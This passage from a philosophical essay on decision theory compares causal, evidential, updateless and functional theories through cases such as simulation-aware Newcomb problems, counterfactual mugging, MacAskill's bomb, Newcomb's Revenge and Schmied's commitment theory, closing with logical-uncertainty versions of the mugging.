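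Cooper and colleagues' main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin, Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, her probability of cooperating on each occasion is 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, where p is Dorothea's probability of cooperating. This is the probability she would have if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and copied the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence in being real is 1/7. CDT permits her best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time. But CDT also permits her worst policy, which is to cooperate about 36% of the time, and it permits never cooperating.

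The assumption about what the simulated agent wants is harder to accept in this case, because Dorothea has to suppose that she might be part of Theodora's thinking while still caring only about Dorothea's prison sentence.

In another version, Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root, which no fixed number of simulations can reproduce. But she could run many simulations, see what fraction cooperate, and take the square root of that fraction. The more simulations she runs, the closer the approximation. Cooper and colleagues show that such approximations exist whenever F is continuous (has no jumps). For any series of increasingly close approximations, one can choose a policy that CDT permits in each so that the chosen policies approach the *ex ante* best ones. However, if the approximations can oscillate, policies that CDT permits in them can approach almost any policy,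 including bad ones.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a credence rule that doesn't require a simulation model, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. The agent divides its credence among all the places where something depends on its policy. Each place gets credence in proportion to how often the agent expects it to occur, multiplied by a weight for how strongly what happens there responds to small changes in the policy. The rule works whenever F is differentiable, meaning roughly that its graph has a definite slope everywhere. CDT then permits exactly those policies from which the *ex ante* value doesn't slope upwards in the direction of any single act. These include every *ex ante* best policy, but they can also include policies that are best only among their near neighbours. CDT permits even the worst policy if the slope there is zero, as it is for one-boxing with a probability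 of 1/2000 against the Predictor that runs two simulations.

The rule doesn't fix a single credence. Against a 75% accurate Predictor, an agent that expects to one-box may have a credence of 1/2 that it is the forecast and suppose that one-boxing would raise the chance of the million from 25% to 75%. It may also have a credence of 2/5 and suppose that the chance would rise from 0 to 75%. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff in both cases, by $249,500 in the first and $299,400 in the second. If the rule allows either credence, it is hard to regard them as estimates of how likely the agent is to be simulated.

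### The poisoned wine

If F has a jump, even a rule this flexible can fail. Suppose the Predictor gives the agent a bottle of wine, which it poisoned the day before if the agent's policy gave *any* chance of drinking it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, because the probability of poison jumps from 0 to 1 once the probability of drinking is above 0.

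Now suppose an agent expects never to drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, so drinking would be better by 1. If it is part of the Predictor's forecast, its choice determines only whether the Predictor poisons wine that the real agent won't drink. The agent therefore prefers to drink as long as it gives some credence to being real, so CDT doesn't permit the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no credence rule can avoid this if it meets two conditions. First, it gives some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and treats the agent's act as making that copy more likely to do the same. Second, it gives no credence to situations that the agent's policy rules out. For example, an agent that feared its wine was already poisoned would have a reason not to drink, but an agent that never drinks could not have had its wine poisoned.

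A Predictor that relied on simulations couldn't create this problem, because it would sometimes fail to detect an agent that rarely drinks. If it ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulated agent drank, drinking with probability p would have an expected value of p − 101p², so the best policy would be to drink about 0.5% of the time.

A similar failure occurs if the real and simulated agents can't randomise independently. Suppose the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The Predictor puts $3 in whichever box the simulated agent doesn't take, or in a random one if the simulated agent takes neither. If the two agents always choose alike, the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither will take one, because it reasons that if it is real, either box is worth $1.50 on average and costs only $1, and that if it is simulated, its choice won't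 matter.

### Seeing the million and losing the toss

In the transparent version, CDT and EDT ordinarily recommend taking both boxes. But if the Predictor works by simulation, it has to show the simulated agent a full box to find out how the real agent would respond to one. An agent that sees a million might therefore be the simulated one, so it can't be sure that the real box contains a million.

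Suppose the Predictor always runs this simulation and never errs. An agent that expects to leave the thousand gives equal credence to being simulated and being real, because both see a full box. If it is simulated, leaving the thousand gains the real agent $999,000, the difference between a million and the thousand it would take from beside an empty box. Leaving the thousand is therefore better by

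0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000.

An agent that expects to take both boxes should instead be certain that it is simulated, since the Predictor would never fill the real box for such an agent. It could then gain the real agent $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000, so CDT rules out taking both. If the agent sees an empty box, it knows it is real and takes the $1,000. CDT thus leads to the best policy here without commitment and without the agent setting aside what it has seen.

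In counterfactual mugging, the Predictor needs a forecast only if the coin lands heads. Suppose it then simulates an agent that believes the coin landed tails. Each result of the toss produces exactly one agent that faces a demand for $100: the simulated one after heads and the real one after tails. With equal credences, paying is better by

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

which is exactly what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reaches the same verdict with a prize of $1,000,000.

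The argument also works when the Predictor in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma demands $9,000 on tails, a case where an EDT agent that was only 90% confident that its two choices matched refused to pay. If the Predictor instead simulates how the agent would respond to the other result, a CDT agent that sees tails has an even chance of being the simulation run after the coin lands heads. Paying then has a higher expected value by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $9,000 = $500.

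Nesov's Predictor never lies, though, and a simulated agent that hears "tails" after the coin has landed heads has been told something false. If the Predictor is honest even with simulated agents, an agent that hears "tails" can infer that it is real, and under CDT it refuses to pay. The argument therefore needs a Predictor that misleads its simulations. Even then, the agent pays only because the coin may really have landed heads, so the argument gives no reason to pay to an agent that is certain it is real and has lost the toss.

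### Predictors that simulate nobody

The first commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that predicting someone's behaviour requires emulating them completely. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* replies that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. If the Predictor couldn't anticipate some process in the agent's brain, the agent could use that process to choose and defeat the prediction. For example, a person who tries to choose "at random" draws on so much of her internal state that a predictor would have to simulate most of her brain.

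This reply applies to agents that are trying to be unpredictable. The Predictor can forecast many other agents from much less information, such as a record of which decision theory they defend. CDT and EDT conflict once the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and it can reach that accuracy without simulating a brain.

The agent may not know how the Predictor makes its forecast. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the Predictor ran a simulation of it and a 99% chance that the forecast came from something it couldn't have influenced. By thirding, its credence that it is the simulation is 0.01/1.01, and the expected payoff of one-boxing is still about $8,900 higher. To two-box, the agent would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the Predictor had not simulated it.

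Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if it knows that the Predictor ran no simulation. They reason that identification might depend only on how a thing behaves or functions. If the prediction will match the agent's act, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy of itself.

This argument is much less convincing than the original. An agent can wonder whether it is a simulation because a simulation would wonder the same thing. But if the forecast is only a note that reads "one box", the note matches the agent's act but can't wonder about anything, so an agent that is wondering can tell that it isn't the note.

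The formal results also treat forecasts the same as other things correlated with the agent's choice. In the smoking case, one could count the gene as depending on the agent's policy. With the earlier figures, a policy of smoking with probability p has an *ex ante* value of −2 − 5p, so a CDT agent following the generalised rule would abstain. Causal theorists who want to one-box and still smoke must explain why an agent might be a forecast but could not be a gene. They can do so if the Predictor reproduces the agent's reasoning, but not if it only reads the agent's DNA.

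## Is the act one would have committed to rational?

An agent that never committed itself, and knows that it isn't a simulation, needs some other reason to leave the thousand behind. One-boxers have long pointed out that they usually end up richer, which even causal theorists accept. If the followers of one theory can expect to end up richer than the followers of another, that seems to be a reason to prefer the first theory. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

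Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, replied that the results show only which choice the Predictor rewards. If someone good at predicting behaviour gives large sums to people who are going to act irrationally, irrational people will be rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed, and added that there were no millions for the two-boxers to take when they chose. He preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational act doesn't cause the reward.

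Lewis also asked whether one-boxers can consistently deny this reply, and Meacham thinks they can. An evidential theorist will say that if an act reliably comes with a large enough reward, it is the rational act, so nobody can predictably pre-reward irrationality. The reply shows that the causal theorist's position is consistent, but it gives one-boxers no reason to abandon their argument.

Gibbard and Harper also turned the argument against EDT, using the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. EDT agents usually leave with a thousand dollars there, while people who take only one box whatever they see usually leave with a million. If we judged theories by how rich their followers become, we would have to prefer this rule to EDT, although the rule looks crazy to both sides. Arntzenius argues against EDT in the same way with bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, on which EDT agents lose money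 and CDT agents make it. Updateless theorists can welcome Gibbard and Harper's example, because they already think an agent should leave the thousand behind when it can see the million.

Intuitions about who is doing well also depend on how one tells the story. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, wrote a short play about two professors. The first, Causey, works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches:

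| | Outlet expected a touch | Outlet expected no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the outlet | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leaves it alone | Worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better in each column, so Causey, a causal theorist, touches every outlet he passes. The scanners are so accurate that he gets a shock every time, while visitors who leave the outlets alone get none.

The second professor, Evidentia, wants other people to suffer as few shocks as possible. Last week a device scanned her brain, and if it expected her not to shock her visitor today, it gave the visitor twenty shocks. Evidentia fires a stun gun at the visitor because doing so is excellent evidence that the twenty shocks never happened. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she puts her fingers in her ears. If she found out, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have foreseen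 that.

Both professors seem to be behaving absurdly, but their situations have the same structure. Anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone ought to approve of Evidentia's shock, and anyone who condemns the shock ought to approve of touching the outlets. Elga suspects that the details of the stories distort our intuitions in at least one of the cases. He concludes that defenders of either theory need to explain why the opposing intuition is tempting, as well as argue for their own view. Evidentia's case weakens the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, because she can cite her results too, and few people find them persuasive.

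### Blaming the inability to bind

Arntzenius and colleagues blamed Eve's loss in Satan's Apple on her inability to bind herself and found no fault with the theory she followed. Meacham generalises this into the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. (One of the three told him that this was a correct reading of their position.)

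The Binding Principle excuses EDT in both cases where its followers end up poor, since binding would have prevented this. It doesn't excuse CDT when the Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, since binding can't help then. Someone who accepts the principle should therefore think that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument favours EDT after all.

The principle also helps CDT in other cases. In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*, a man knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death reliably predicted weeks ago which city he would be in. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, CDT favours Damascus, and if he expects to go to Damascus, it favours Aleppo. In Meacham's version, he is halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. If he is still outside after dark, jackals will eat him, which would be much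 worse than meeting Death in a city. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, before hurrying to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to one direction, he could spend those hours in a tavern instead.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because it resembles an earlier defence of CDT that he finds unconvincing. In that defence, some philosophers pointed out that the man's indecision tends to disappear if he can choose between the cities at random. But if he has a coin whose result Death cannot predict, his chance of survival rises from almost nothing to 50%. He has an extra option and faces a less capable Death, so this is a different decision problem. CDT's advice in the second problem doesn't excuse its advice in the first. Similarly, if Eve would have been fine had she been able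 to bind herself, that only shows she would have been fine in a different situation. Omniscience would also help her, but a decision theory still has to give good advice to people who aren't omniscient.

Meacham accepts only the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a rule if *no* rule could avoid it without binding the agent in advance. Some rules do avoid these results, including his own committal decision theory. He doesn't think this is decisive against standard decision theory, because the alternatives have drawbacks too. One he lists is that the evidential version of his theory recommends leaving the thousand in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

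The weaker principle is more useful against CDT in Satan's Apple than in Newcomb's problem. Eve's own acts leave her better off if she stops in time, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem that adopts committal decision theory after the Predictor has filled the boxes cannot cause the million to be there. Agents that have always followed the theory are usually rich, but a causal theorist can reply that once the boxes are filled, no rule could get an agent the million if it wasn't already in the box.

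Schwarz accepts the comparison between binding and randomising but finds both defences more attractive than Meacham does. He has argued that ideally rational agents need the ability to randomise, and has some sympathy for the idea that they also need the ability to bind themselves. On this view, Eve is in trouble because she lacks an ability that ideally rational agents need. But it doesn't follow that an agent without the ability should act as though it had used it.

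### From what to be to what to do

As Schwarz sees it, a rational agent may end up one-boxing but can never rationally decide to. Many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were not evidential theorists. After some discussion, they agreed that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent, where an EDT agent would take both. They were impressed by the value of being committed. Schwarz describes how this thought can develop into a new decision theory:

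1. If you hear about the game before the prediction, you should bind yourself to one-boxing.
2. You may not hear about it in time, so you should bind yourself now to one-boxing in any Newcomb problem you ever face.
3. More generally, you should become an agent that always makes the choices that successful agents make in a given situation.
4. Such an agent needn't choose blindly. It can deliberately pick an act *because* successful agents are disposed to perform it.

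The first three steps concern what kind of agent to become. The last step treats the disposition as a reason for the act. Without it, the argument doesn't show that an agent standing in front of the boxes should one-box. Schwarz counts functional decision theory (FDT) among the theories that result.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that we can keep what is attractive about the first three steps without taking the fourth. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates first, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may think that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing, yet do more good by keeping promises and almost never lying than by calculating each time. MacAskill proposes a *global* version of CDT, which assesses acts, dispositions, rules and anything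 else by their expected effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a disposition that is rational to have. He sees no contradiction in this, because the act and the disposition are different things.

Demski, who commented on a draft, replied that the two assessments should agree, because the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should prescribe the best acts. He also pointed out that if CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT by their own standards, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT.

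Meacham calls a rule *self-recommending* if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. No rule can be expected to recommend itself to every agent. For example, an agent that knows how a coin landed but will soon forget has reason to want a rule of betting on that result. Even if we set aside agents that expect to forget things, change their values or break the rule, neither standard theory always recommends itself. EDT does not recommend itself in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, nor does CDT in Satan's Apple.

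Self-recommendation is attractive, but a causal theorist can deny that the correct theory must have it. MacAskill thinks that learning utilitarianism is true could make some people worse at promoting wellbeing, and this wouldn't show that utilitarianism is false. Elga gives causal theorists a similar reply. If Causey expects to pass many outlets, he would benefit from becoming someone who leaves them alone, and perhaps he is irrational for not trying, or for continuing to work in that building. Neither criticism shows that he is wrong to touch an outlet once it has scanned him.

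### Newcomb's Revenge

One-boxing isn't obviously the best disposition to have. Schwarz imagines another game, *Newcomb's Revenge*, with the same two boxes. Here the Predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it expects that the agent would two-box in the *original* problem, and leaves the box empty if it expects that the agent would one-box there.

Nothing is gained by one-boxing in Newcomb's Revenge, so everyone takes both boxes. If the Predictor doesn't make mistakes, the two kinds of agent receive:

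| Disposition in the original problem | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent equally likely to face either game can expect $500,500 if it is a one-boxer and $501,000 if it is a two-boxer. One-boxing is the better disposition only if the probability of facing the original problem rather than Newcomb's Revenge is above about 50.03%. Schwarz thinks that neither game is more far-fetched, and that we can't say which disposition would serve us better without knowing more about the world.

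Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claims for FDT to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge fails this condition because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different game. Schwarz sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than Newcomb's problem, because both Predictors give money to agents with a disposition they happen to favour. The restriction does help to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor rewards the same choice that the agent has to make, but it doesn't support the claim that one-boxers do better over their lives as a whole.

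Newcomb's Revenge doesn't show that an updateless agent would choose badly either. The agent's policy covers both games, so if it had originally thought Newcomb's Revenge was more likely, it would two-box in the original problem as well. But then the agent has no general reason to one-box, because its choice depends on which predictors it expected to meet.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that we should expect to meet the first kind much more often. People constantly judge one another's character and offer trust, money or power to those who seem unlikely to abuse it. These offers resemble Newcomb's problem, and the person who gives up a small gain to be trustworthy usually does well. Predictors who punish people for being trustworthy in some other situation are rare.

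Schwarz replied that such cases look like Newcomb problems only if we assume that people care about nothing except money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about others, about their integrity and reputation, and about punishing unfair offers. In his earlier post *On Functional Decision Theory*, he described how to build a cooperative agent by changing what it wants instead of how it decides. His example is a prisoner and her clone, who each get five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the prisoner minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with these concerns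 can stay silent. A CDT agent with enough pride would also rather suffer exposure than pay a blackmailer.

This agent resembles the resolute chooser with an internal forfeit, and it would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises. He concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's recommendations correct. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and you will never face such a choice again. Under FDT you still refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

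In another of his cases, FDT recommends a policy that the agent could never have gained by committing to. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his own life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having the child, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none, so under FDT he has the child. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life. The man's existence depended on his father's choice, and he could not have made a commitment early enough to influence it.

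### The bomb

MacAskill describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if there is a bomb inside, the agent will burn slowly to death. The Predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. It put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take Left. It made only one mistake in every trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in Left, along with a note saying that the Predictor expected it to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever react to what it does.

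A commenter pointed out that the description doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The Predictor would see the simulated agent take Left and leave out the bomb, so this policy almost never costs anything. An updateless agent would follow it and take Right on seeing a bomb. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the Predictor forecast what the agent would do *if it saw a bomb*.

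Suppose the agent would give up a billion dollars to avoid burning to death. If it also takes Left whenever there is no bomb, its two policies compare as follows:

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Chance that there is a bomb | Expected cost beforehand | Cost once the agent sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | One in a trillion trillion | Less than a trillionth of a cent | $1,000,000,000 |
| Take Right | Almost certain | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

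A policy of taking Left is better beforehand unless death would be as bad as losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. An agent following FDT or an updateless theory therefore takes Left and burns to death. An agent following CDT or EDT pays $100 and lives.

MacAskill thinks this is more implausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends. It also violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act with the best result. A theory of expected utility then has no uncertainty left to deal with.

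Demski replied that the probabilities are part of the problem. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that takes Left will do better than an agent that takes Right. He thinks that complaining about the rare case in which it meets a bomb is like calling a bet irrational because it lost, when the odds were overwhelmingly favourable. If a description mentions how often the Predictor errs, we should judge agents by how they do across all the cases the description covers.

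The comparison with a bet omits what makes the case difficult. The agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and walk away, whereas a gambler who has lost can't undo the bet. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but can still refuse to hand over his stake. The agent in counterfactual mugging is in the same position, so anyone who thinks that agent should refuse to pay will not find Demski's reply convincing.

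MacAskill also doubts that earlier probabilities are the right standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by your earlier beliefs, you should choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. This objection fails because an updateless agent uses its earlier beliefs to evaluate policies, and even by those beliefs the best policy was to choose hummus if you found you preferred it.

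Another discussion on MacAskill's post came closer to the central disagreement. One commenter observed that, before opening its eyes, even a selfish agent would want to bind itself to taking Left. On this view, taking Right seems correct only because the agent failed to make a beneficial commitment. Another replied that the agent could accept this and still say that taking Right is now rational, since it made no such commitment. The first commenter agreed, so both could accept every figure in the table and still conclude that an uncommitted agent should take Right and save its life.

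The advice to take Left also depends on extraordinary confidence in the Predictor. Suppose the agent originally gave a one-in-a-million chance that the Predictor merely guesses, and so plants the bomb half the time whatever the agent's policy. Taking Left then carries a one-in-two-million risk of death, equivalent to losing $500 on the same scale, while taking Right still costs about $100, so even an updateless theory recommends Right to this agent. Nobody has evidence to justify much greater confidence in a real predictor, so the theory would hardly ever recommend burning to death in practice. But MacAskill can stipulate the agent's beliefs, and the stipulated case fairly tests whether the theory is correct.

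### A theory of commitment

Schmied suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. He proposes to reserve decision theory for the question of which choices are rational, and to treat the study of updateless choice as a separate subject, *commitment theory*, which is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

Schmied's theory begins with what he calls the *great commitment*, which is to commit oneself now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He thinks that making this commitment is good by definition and that everyone should do it as soon as possible. A person who has made it will refuse to pay blackmailers and will pay the driver on reaching the city, just as an FDT agent would. She doesn't have to believe that she can change the past, and she may think that paying the driver is irrational but find that she can't bring herself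 to do otherwise. Schmied compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early and then doing so despite not wanting to. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment on seeing the bomb.

He prefers this to MacAskill's global CDT partly because of counterfactual mugging, where an agent that assesses its dispositions after learning the result of the coin toss still refuses to pay. An agent that has already made the great commitment pays because the commitment covers this case.

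But it isn't true by definition that an agent benefits from making the great commitment. As with the CDT agent that rewrote itself at noon, committing to one-box helps only against Predictors whose information reflects the commitment. Schmied answers that hardly anyone needs to worry about this, because nobody has predicted our earlier selves accurately enough to tell whether we would make the commitment. That may be so, but it is a fact about our circumstances, and so is the rarity of predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge.

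The proposal also doesn't help an agent that hasn't made the commitment. If the agent first hears of the idea while looking at the bomb, making the commitment then would lead to its death and gain it nothing. Schmied can explain why a committed person takes Left and why people might want to be like that, but he doesn't give an uncommitted person a reason to imitate them.

Some updateless theorists will think it concedes too much to say that we should make our future selves irrational. Rationality is at least partly about what one *should* do, and they hoped to show that an agent should simply act rationally at all times. The concession abandons this hope before anyone has shown that it is misguided. It might also win converts but leave lasting confusion about what the theory claims. A defender can answer that rationality may have two parts, choosing well and keeping commitments, but then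 someone would have to say which part prevails when the agent is looking at the bomb.

Schmied himself doesn't regard commitment theory as the whole truth. His essay is part of the series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which presents the theory as a starting point and then defends the metaphysical claims he thinks a full account needs.

Other philosophers have argued that it can be rational to keep a commitment against one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys two kinds of argument for this. Some claim that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. Others claim that if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act as it prescribes, even when the agent would prefer something else. The first kind is of little use to an agent that never made the relevant decision. The second could apply to such an agent, but it has to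 justify the inference from a good procedure to a rational act, which MacAskill rejects.

### Arguing from verdicts

Much of this debate consists of examples in which one theory's recommendation seems absurd. MacAskill uses the bomb this way, and Schwarz uses the one-dollar blackmailer. Meacham says outright that committal decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. A general objection to this method is that choosing a theory because it gives the verdicts we already hold gets the order of justification backwards. A verdict that one should take Right is a claim that the reasons for taking Right outweigh the reasons against it. If the verdict is correct, those reasons make it correct, so the verdict can't be an additional reason.

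This applies to the case for FDT. Many people think that an agent should smoke in the case of the harmless gene and cooperate with its copy. The obvious reason for smoking is that we should choose acts for what they bring about, not to produce good news. But cooperating with a copy also looks like producing good news. FDT reconciles the two verdicts by treating the agent as a function that both copies compute, so that in some sense its decision settles what each of them does. Any independent grounds for thinking of agents in this way support the theory. If the only ground is that it yields both verdicts, the theory gives no reason for either of them.

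A strong intuition might still be evidence of reasons that nobody has yet put into words. A chess master's sense that a move is bad deserves respect even if she can't explain it, because she has trained it on thousands of finished games. No one has comparable experience with infallible predictors, and Elga's example of the professors suggests that our intuitions about such cases change with superficial details. But the examples can help us find reasons, which we can then examine separately.

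The bomb case suggests two reasons. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent should use everything it knows and choose the best outcome still open to it, which is appealing in other cases too. Demski's reason is that an agent should do what is best according to the probabilities that define its problem. This also has some appeal in other cases, but it is less complete because it doesn't specify whose probabilities they are. The last person in the universe, for example, may have had no beliefs about the Predictor before reading its note.

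## From which earlier standpoint is the commitment judged?

An agent can act as it would have committed itself to act only if it knows which of its earlier beliefs the commitment would have been based on. Different earlier beliefs can lead to different acts.

A causal theorist would pick the moment before the Predictor made its forecast, since that is the last time a commitment could have helped. But if the Predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, the agent had no beliefs by then. Meacham's committal decision theory uses the agent's "initial" credences, and he mentions three things this could mean:

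- the credences the agent actually started out with;
- its "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence whatsoever;
- the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

Objective Bayesians think ur-priors are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. The starred version of Meacham's formula adds a fourth option, the agent's present estimate of its initial credences.

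In counterfactual mugging, the choice of earlier standpoint can determine whether the agent should pay, because a policy of paying is worthwhile only if the earlier probability of heads, h, was above 1/101, or about 0.0099. Suppose an agent started out convinced, for no good reason, that the Predictor's coin lands heads only once in 200 tosses, and that with no evidence it should have treated the two sides as equally likely. It no longer remembers its first credence in heads, but it is 90% confident that it was 0.005 and 10% confident that it was 0.5. The coin lands tails.

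| Earlier beliefs | Value of a policy of paying | Act on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Actual first credences (h = 0.005) | 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50 | Refuse |
| Credences on no evidence (h = 0.5) | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | Pay |
| Present estimate of first credences | 0.9 × (−$49.50) + 0.1 × $4,950 = $450.45 | Pay |

In the last row, the agent pays even though it thinks its first self would probably have refused to commit. The possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that even a small chance its first self thought the coin fair is enough to justify paying.

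### Evidence about the coin and evidence about the toss

Moving the standpoint earlier doesn't always change the act, because an updateless agent's policy can respond to evidence. Suppose that on Sunday the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 99.5% of the time or 0.5% of the time. On Monday it tests the coin and finds that the rate is 0.5%. On Tuesday the coin lands tails and the Predictor asks for $100.

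By the agent's beliefs on Monday, a policy of paying is worth −$49.50. On Sunday, the agent believed the probability of heads was 0.5, so a policy of always paying was worth $4,950, but a policy of paying only if the test showed a bias towards heads was worth $4,974.75. The agent would have chosen the second policy on Sunday, so it should refuse to pay by either day's beliefs.

They disagree if the agent learns something about the toss instead. Suppose the Predictor tosses a fair coin on Sunday night, and on Monday a witness who is right 99.5% of the time says it landed tails. The agent's credence in heads drops to 0.005, so by its Monday beliefs it should again refuse. On Sunday, however, it would have wanted to pay even after such a report, because if the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have worked out what the agent would do on tails, and on tails the witness would almost certainly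 have said "tails".

Unlike the test result, the witness's report depends on the coin toss. An agent that judges its policy from Monday's standpoint uses the report to rule out the branch in which the policy benefits the agent, just as an ordinary EDT or CDT agent uses the Predictor's announcement.

This is a reason to go back as far as possible, to beliefs held on no evidence. But those beliefs have to supply every probability the agent needs, including how likely it was to meet a Predictor that rewards payers or a No-mega that rewards refusers. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), list principles for setting these priors, such as treating hypotheses alike or favouring simpler and more natural hypotheses. They add that working out a prior this way will often take too much computation. The principles can also conflict, and an agent that changes principles may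 change what it "would have" committed to.

### Mugging with a digit of pi

Even an earlier self with no evidence might be able to do arithmetic. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov's follow-up to his original case, replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The Predictor says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, an even digit, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the Predictor would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. The Predictor would have played the game whatever the digit was, and isn't choosing digits to make money.

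An agent that hasn't worked out the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, would gain an expected $4,950 by committing to pay, but one that has worked it out would lose $100. With the coin, the agent can judge the commitment from a time before the toss. The digit was always even, so the agent has to judge from a state in which it hadn't calculated the digit. It must therefore decide which calculations to ignore as well as which evidence.

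Standard probability theory doesn't help here. Meacham's agents spread their credence over possibilities. If these are all logically consistent, as the standard theory requires, the digit is even in every one. An agent with no evidence would then already be certain that the digit is even, and would refuse.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying. An AI has to write a program that will face this kind of mugging over the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and any winnings go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays, which is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks odd and even are equally likely should take the bet, so it writes a program that pays even when faced with a proof that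 the digit is even, although to the program this looks like handing over $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

To avoid rewriting itself, an AI would need to reason like that program. It would need a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements and would have to keep caring about what happens in worlds it has since proved impossible. The post calls this conclusion startling but hard to avoid.

It is also unclear what the Predictor is supposed to forecast. If the digit is odd, the Predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even. Nesov suggests finding the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit, replacing its output with "even", and running the rest. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if a mathematical truth were false. The result depends on how the Predictor modifies the program, and an agent that knew the method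 could rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. This problem disappears if the Predictor asks only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since it can run the agent's program with that input. But an agent that checks the digit will find that it has been misinformed.

Another commenter proposed comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a falsehood. The Predictor could go by the shorter proof. This seems to work when the digit is much harder to calculate than the agent's behaviour is to predict. It may fail when the mathematical fact is easy, although an agent that could see the answer at once would never have wanted to commit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) records an attempt to build the prior by scoring each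 theory on how many consistency requirements it meets. The attempt runs into trouble at the same point, when the Predictor has to evaluate what the agent would have done if the digit had been different.

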